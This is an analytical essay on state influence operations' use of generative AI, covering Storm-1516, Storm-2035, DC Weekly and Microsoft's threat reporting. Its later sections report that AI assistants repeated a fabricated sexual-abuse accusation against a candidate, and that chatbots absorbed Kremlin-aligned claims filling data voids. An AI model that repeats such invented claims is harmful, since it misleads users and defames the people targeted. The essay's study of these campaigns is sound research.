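The video shows a man using the name of a real former student at the school where Walz taught. The Post found the former student in Hawaii. He said he had never met Walz, and he looked nothing like the man in the video. The operators had stolen an identity that few viewers could recognise, which fits Microsoft's point about little-known people, but the deception would have worked just as well with an ordinary actor.

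Microsoft said only that the video showed signs of manipulation and that researchers disagreed about the type and degree. It cited Check Your Fact's *Did A Former Student Accuse Tim Walz Of Sexual Assault?* (2024), which reported that a scan by TrueMedia, a non-profit that makes a deepfake detector, had found AI-generated audio. Payne (2024), in *AI-Generated Video Does NOT Provide Authentic Claim About Purported Sexual Assault Allegation*, relied on several detection tools and called the video AI-generated. But TrueMedia's founder, Oren Etzioni, told the Post he thought that the footage was most likely real and that the audio had undergone "various kinds of transformations".

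Farid and Lyu's students found no clear evidence of AI. Farid thought the odd movements around the mouth came from video compression. He later told Williams (2024), in *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, that the audio showed minor signs of AI but the face showed none, and that an impersonator was more likely. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer in New Zealand, told Williams that the video was probably a deepfake because the teeth seemed to merge and the eyebrows moved at the wrong moments, but he admitted that the low resolution made it hard to be sure.

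Later government findings strengthened the case that Russia was responsible for the video but did not establish how it was made. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) attributed the false claims to Russian actors and mentioned "several indicators of manipulation" without specifying AI. In December, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* accused the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise of having "manipulated a video" about a vice-presidential candidate, but did not say how.

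In 2025 SGDSN, the French government's defence and security secretariat, called the video a probable deepfake made with the real man's features. This is weak evidence, because its cited source is the Washington Post article, in which most of the experts thought the opposite. Farid's explanation of the face seems better, though the voice may still have been altered with AI.

Even a staged video may depend on AI at a later step. The Treasury said the Moscow centre, funded by Russian military intelligence, had used generative AI to quickly write false stories for a network of at least 100 fake news sites, so that the sites seemed to corroborate one another. The centre ran the AI tools on its own server to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block it. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* cites a Bloomberg investigation that found military intelligence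 had also paid for the AI tools used to make Storm-1516's videos. These findings make Storm-1516 a poor example of propaganda without AI, though neither shows that the hit-and-run or Walz videos were made with it.

### Iranian websites, broadcasts and hacking

Iran's clearest use of AI in the election was to rewrite other people's articles. In August 2024 Microsoft described four fake US news sites run by the Iranian group Storm-2035, as part of a wider campaign active since at least 2020. The sites targeted readers on both sides of US politics. Nio Thinker insulted Donald Trump at length for liberal readers, while Savannah Time claimed to be a source of conservative news in Georgia. Code on the web pages and clues in the articles suggested that the operators were using AI tools to write headlines and keywords and to rephrase stolen text. This hid the text's original source and helped the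 sites appear in search results.

Microsoft had seen no significant promotion of the sites on social media, though it thought this might begin closer to the election. A week later, OpenAI said in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) that it had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to the operation and had seen no sign that the content reached a meaningful audience. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) adds that the accounts had produced articles for five websites and short comments for more than a dozen fake personas on X. The evidence of AI use is unusually strong because Microsoft inferred it from the websites and OpenAI could confirm it from its account records.

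Despite the sites' low readership, Microsoft found in October that each was still publishing about eight articles a week. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes another round of bans after the operators returned to generate comments for fake X accounts. The Hill's *US adversaries using AI to enhance disinformation effort ahead of election* quotes an intelligence official as saying that AI could help Iran overcome language barriers. Iran could benefit from this even without a large audience.

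In December 2023 another Iranian group, Cotton Sandstorm, which works for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, hacked three online streaming services and interrupted news channels with a fake broadcast about Palestinian casualties. Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas*, published in February 2024, describes the newsreader as apparently AI-generated. Viewers and news outlets in the United Arab Emirates, Canada and the United Kingdom reported interruptions that matched the group's claims. It is unclear how many people saw the broadcast, but they did not have to choose to watch it.

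The Iranian group Cotton Sandstorm probed election-related websites in US swing states in April 2024 and studied major American media outlets in May. As of 23 October, Microsoft had not seen it launch an influence operation against the election. Another Iranian operation, a fake American activist group called Bushnell's Men, had urged people not to vote because of US support for Israel. Microsoft did not report any use of AI in either case.

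Microsoft also did not report any use of AI in the phishing of a presidential campaign. In June 2024 Mint Sandstorm, part of the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence unit, sent a senior campaign official an email containing a malicious link. The email came from the compromised account of a former senior adviser, which made it more credible than good writing alone could have. AI may still have helped write the email, as it had helped Crimson Sandstorm with phishing emails according to the February account records, but Microsoft gave no evidence either way. By September US authorities had accused Iranian hackers of stealing material from Trump's campaign and sending it to people associated with Biden's campaign and to news organisations.

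## How Microsoft's warnings compare with its findings

Microsoft usually announced a threat report with a shorter blog post, and some of the posts were more alarming than the findings they introduced. *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* announced the April 2024 report that covered Taiwan's election. The title is accurate, since China was producing more AI content, but it doesn't mention how little effect the content seemed to have. Further down, Microsoft wrote that there was "little evidence" the content had swayed opinion and that its chances of affecting election results remained low, though it forecast that China's experiments "may prove more effective down the line".

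The opening also made a stronger claim than the body. It said China was using fake accounts to find out what divided US voters, in order to sow division and "possibly influence the outcome" of the presidential election. The list of key findings said that the accounts' questions "could be" a way to gather intelligence. Six months later, US intelligence agencies judged that China was not trying to influence the presidential race.

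The October 2024 post has a more serious problem. Microsoft (2024) wrote that Russian actors were still creating "AI-enhanced deepfake videos" about Kamala Harris, and gave Storm-1516's Zambian poaching video as an example. In the report behind the post, Microsoft describes that video as an on-camera interview with a fake park ranger, and concludes that simpler techniques reach further than AI. The post also lists the Tim Walz video alongside the supposed deepfakes, although researchers disagreed about whether it was made with AI. However, Microsoft added that most of the videos had received "minimal engagement".

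The same post claimed that deceptive foreign content "can significantly impact public perception and electoral outcomes" and that history had shown this, but it gave no example. Microsoft's September post, *Russian election interference efforts focus on the Harris-Walz campaign* (2024), matched its report more closely. It led with staged videos and their view counts, and mentioned AI only in a forecast.

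Most of Microsoft's alarm about AI is in titles, opening sentences and forecasts, while its findings are restrained. The main exception is the poaching video, where the post was wrong about the evidence itself.

### In the press

Thubron covered the April forecast for the technology site TechSpot under the headline *Microsoft issues warning on China's use of generative AI to disrupt US elections*. The headline implied a plan to disrupt elections, but Microsoft had forecast only that China would at least "create and amplify AI-generated content to benefit its interests". Thubron's article did say that the content might not have much influence yet.

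The text of an Associated Press (AP) story about the February 2024 account records overstated Microsoft's findings. In *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI*, Bajak (2024) wrote that Microsoft's post offered insight into how US rivals used language models to breach networks and "conduct influence operations", but none of the post's case studies involved publishing propaganda.

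In 2025 Microsoft's own title was calmer than AP's headline about the same report. *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (Microsoft, 2025) announced that year's *Digital Defense Report*, the company's annual security review. It said that money had motivated at least 52% of attacks with a known motive, and espionage alone 4%. AP's headline was "Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US" (Klepper, 2025). The figures in AP's story came from Microsoft's report, so AP had picked out a different part of it.

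### Microsoft's commercial interest

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sells both AI and security products. The February 2024 post promotes one of the security products. Gary McGraw, who has long worked in computer security and helped found the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, asked Bajak why companies did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create".

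McGraw was talking about the security of language models, and did not accuse Microsoft of exaggerating foreign propaganda. Outside experts were not always calmer than Microsoft. Edward Amoroso, a New York University professor and former chief security officer of AT&T, told Bajak that AI would eventually become one of the most powerful weapons of every nation's military.

Microsoft's best defence against a charge of exaggerating the threat is that it published the low-reach findings itself. It put "fails to sway" in a heading of the Taiwan report, and in April 2024 it said that simple forgeries drew several times more views than synthetic videos. A company that wanted only to sell protection against deepfakes would have had little reason to publish either. But Microsoft also sells generative AI, and that business benefits from reports that propagandists gain little from the technology. Microsoft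 therefore has commercial reasons both to exaggerate the threat and to play it down, and neither shows whether the findings are right.

Microsoft's September 2024 report also urged journalists, policymakers and election officials to be "wary of overinflating the threat" from Russian hacktivists, groups that attack websites for political effect. The advice is limited evidence of restraint, because it was not about AI and appears under a heading that calls such groups one of Russia's "most acute threats" to the election.

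### What AI changed at DC Weekly

DC Weekly, one of the fake American outlets that Storm-1516 used to launder its stories, was already publishing when it started using AI. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) could therefore compare the site before and after the change. Most of the researchers worked at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which had helped to expose the site. They collected a nearly complete record of its posts before the exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

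Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The model's notes sometimes ended up in the published text. One article from the first day carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it, and later notes mentioned instructions to favour Republicans and to be cynical about NATO. The operators also had AI score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

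After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. The team used that baseline because a lull just before the switch would have exaggerated the increase.

The site also seems to have covered a wider range of topics. The team used a statistical model to estimate the share *p* of each article that belonged to each of 28 topics, and calculated the article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. This is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article spreads more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the team describes it as almost double. Entropy measures how mixed each article is, so it is only indirect evidence of variety across the whole site. The longer list of sources is more direct evidence.

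To test quality, the team surveyed 880 American adults using 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the site switched to AI and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Because the older articles were copied from other outlets, coming close to them was a good result for the AI versions.

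The study has no data on costs, and the team could not rule out that something besides the software had also changed at the site. The survey gave people articles to read, so it doesn't show how many would have found them on their own. Even so, the study is good evidence that AI helped a real operation publish much more without making its articles noticeably less convincing.

### Why views per video can mislead

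In 2024, Microsoft mostly compared the view counts of individual videos, a measure that would miss nearly everything AI did for DC Weekly. The site laundered over a dozen invented stories, including one that President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media posts repeated that story, as did members of the US Congress. The articles that AI rewrote mostly made the site look like a working newspaper, so they could be useful to Storm-1516 even if hardly anyone read them.

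AI can also increase an operation's total audience by letting it publish more. If the same staff publish 2.4 times as many items and the average audience per item stays the same, the total audience also grows 2.4 times, even though each item looks as unsuccessful as before. Higher output also lets operators try more stories in the hope that one spreads widely. But the average audience may well fall as output rises, and it may have been close to zero to begin with. Spamouflage, for example, posted hundreds of thousands of videos that almost nobody watched.

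### The French websites

Later sites worked in much the same way. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles dated December 2024 to December 2025 from 84 fake news sites that earlier investigations had attributed to Storm-1516. They found leaked prompts or similar traces of AI in about 9% of the articles, across 50 of the sites.

In one case, the model ended an article with a checklist of its ten instructions and how it had followed them. The instructions included rewriting the source in French, removing any mention of other media, condemning President Emmanuel Macron and Zelensky, and speaking well of Vladimir Putin. The checklist marked one instruction, to dwell on France's economic problems, as not applicable because the source had not mentioned them.

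Icard and colleagues compared the fake articles with 2,385 from a mainstream French press group. In the average fake article, 11% of sentences contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the real press. Nearly 10% of the fake articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the real ones. The two collections differ in purpose and publisher as well as in the use of AI, so the poor quality can't be attributed to AI alone. The 9% is also approximate, because the team used a language model to find the leaks and did not check its accuracy against human judgements.

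To find out which model the operators had used, the team asked seven models to rewrite the articles. The method assumes that a model changes AI-written text less than human-written text. The results fitted an earlier attribution to Meta's Llama 3 family, but also pointed to models from the French company Mistral. Anyone can download Llama 3 and run it privately, so the study covers a kind of AI use that OpenAI and Microsoft could easily miss in their account records. The study did not measure how many people read the articles.

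### From X to Google searches

*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) provides better evidence about audiences. It followed 11 false Storm-1516 stories about extravagant purchases by Zelensky or his wife, Olena Zelenska, between July 2023 and December 2024. The stories contained unusual words. For instance, almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Bugatti together before Storm-1516 claimed that the couple had bought a Bugatti.

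For each story, the team compared the weeks after its release with the four weeks before. The table gives the average change in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| | Posts about Zelensky on X that matched the story | Posts about Zelensky on X that implied corruption | Google searches for Zelensky that matched the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before release | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
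| Week of release | +7.6* | +6.8* | +5.3* |
| One week later | +0.9* | −0.6 | +2.5* |
| Two weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8* |

Fake accounts could have inflated the figures for X, but they would not explain the Google searches. The team also got similar results after removing the X accounts with the fewest followers. The middle column suggests that the stories added to talk of corruption instead of replacing other accusations. That column is the least precise measure because a language model classified the posts and missed about four in ten of those that human coders had marked as implying corruption.

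Each story's effect was brief, but Storm-1516 kept releasing new ones. Warren and colleagues estimate that the 11 stories together raised the share of posts implying corruption by about a tenth over the 18 months. They also suggest that the operation as a whole may have influenced 7 to 10% of discussion of its chosen topics. That figure is much less certain because they assumed that Storm-1516's other stories were as effective as these 11, which made up only 17% of its known output.

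People may search for a story because they doubt it or because they believe it, and the study did not measure opinions or votes. Earlier research on Russian influence operations looked for changes in both and found none, which casts doubt on Microsoft's October 2024 claim about "electoral outcomes". Warren and colleagues reply that those studies compared people who saw the original messages with people who did not, and so missed anyone who heard a story second-hand. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill argued that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing their minds, because politicians may mistake the conversation for public opinion.

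The study supports Microsoft's decision to take Storm-1516 seriously, but not the warnings about AI, because it did not compare stories made with AI to stories made without AI. French government analysts found that Storm-1516's stories spread mainly through influencers it had paid.

### The forecast in 2025 and 2026

In April 2024, Microsoft said that Chinese AI content might become more effective. Its warning the following year was much stronger and covered other states too. In its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2025) wrote that the use of AI in influence operations had "picked up aggressively" in the previous six months, and told governments to prepare for operations in which AI was "not just a tool, but the core strategy".

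The report included a chart of the AI content that Microsoft had attributed to hostile states. Klepper reported more than 200 instances in July 2025, more than double the number a year earlier and over ten times the number in 2023. Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in AI-Aided Cyberattacks*, wrote that the number had risen more than fourfold since July 2024. Both statements can be true, but the July 2024 figure would be about 100 by Klepper's account and about 50 by Zhou's.

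AI use had clearly grown in the samples Microsoft assessed, though some of the growth may have come from better detection or a wider search. DC Weekly alone published 22,889 articles in eight months, many of them AI-written, so the count is far from complete. It also measures output, while the forecast was about effect. Microsoft says it also rates AI content by its stakes, reach and persistence, but the counts were the numbers that were widely reported.

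The next *Digital Defense Report* gave the subject less prominence. Its table of contents has a heading for nation-state threats but none for influence operations, and none of the ten takeaways Microsoft chose from it is about influence operations (Microsoft, 2026). The closest is a remark that synthetic content "erodes confidence in digital communications".

Other sources suggest that the operations had not slowed down. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025), an analysis by the monitoring company NewsGuard, found that Russian influence operations had overtaken official state media as the largest source of false claims about the war in Ukraine, and that Storm-1516 was the most prominent of these operations. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the group produced stories twice as fast in early 2026 as a year earlier.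 Cheaper production with AI is a plausible reason for the increase, but neither source measures how much it contributed.

### The Talarico video

Late in the 2026 US midterm campaign, researchers said that Kremlin-backed groups were reviving tactics from earlier elections (Bond, 2026, *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*). One example was a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual abuse. It appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began.

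The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as likely AI-generated. The paper's author, Jessica Brandt, used to run the US intelligence centre that tracked foreign influence. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516. The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

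That is at least eight times the audience of the AI-voiced Harris video of 2024, so AI content from a state-linked group can now reach a large audience quickly. This broadly fits Microsoft's forecast, although the forecast was about China. But the video making a similar accusation against Walz got more than 5 million views on X in its first 24 hours, and it may not have used AI. The comparison is rough, because Walz was running for national office and his video, unlike the Talarico one, wasn't cut short by a suspension. Still, it gives no reason to think that AI drew viewers to the Talarico video.

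By the next morning, according to NewsGuard, the AI assistants Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot were repeating the accusation to users who asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. NewsGuard said AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, did the same and cited pages that did not mention the matter. Neither company answered NewsGuard's questions. In September, both had announced safeguards for the midterms, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context".

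Microsoft's 2024 warnings focused on the use of AI to make propaganda, but in this case its own assistant was helping to spread it. Brandt thought Storm-1516 might have benefited without trying to influence the chatbots. She also argued that chatbots can spread a false story to far more people than a social media post can, but she gave no figure for how many users had asked about Talarico.

Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* on a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Chatbots had much poorer results in a test for the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) on topics chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026)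 found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers.

GDI's figure is close to a worst case because GDI looked for gaps in the coverage. But a newly invented accusation is in such a gap until journalists and fact-checkers have had time to publish about it.
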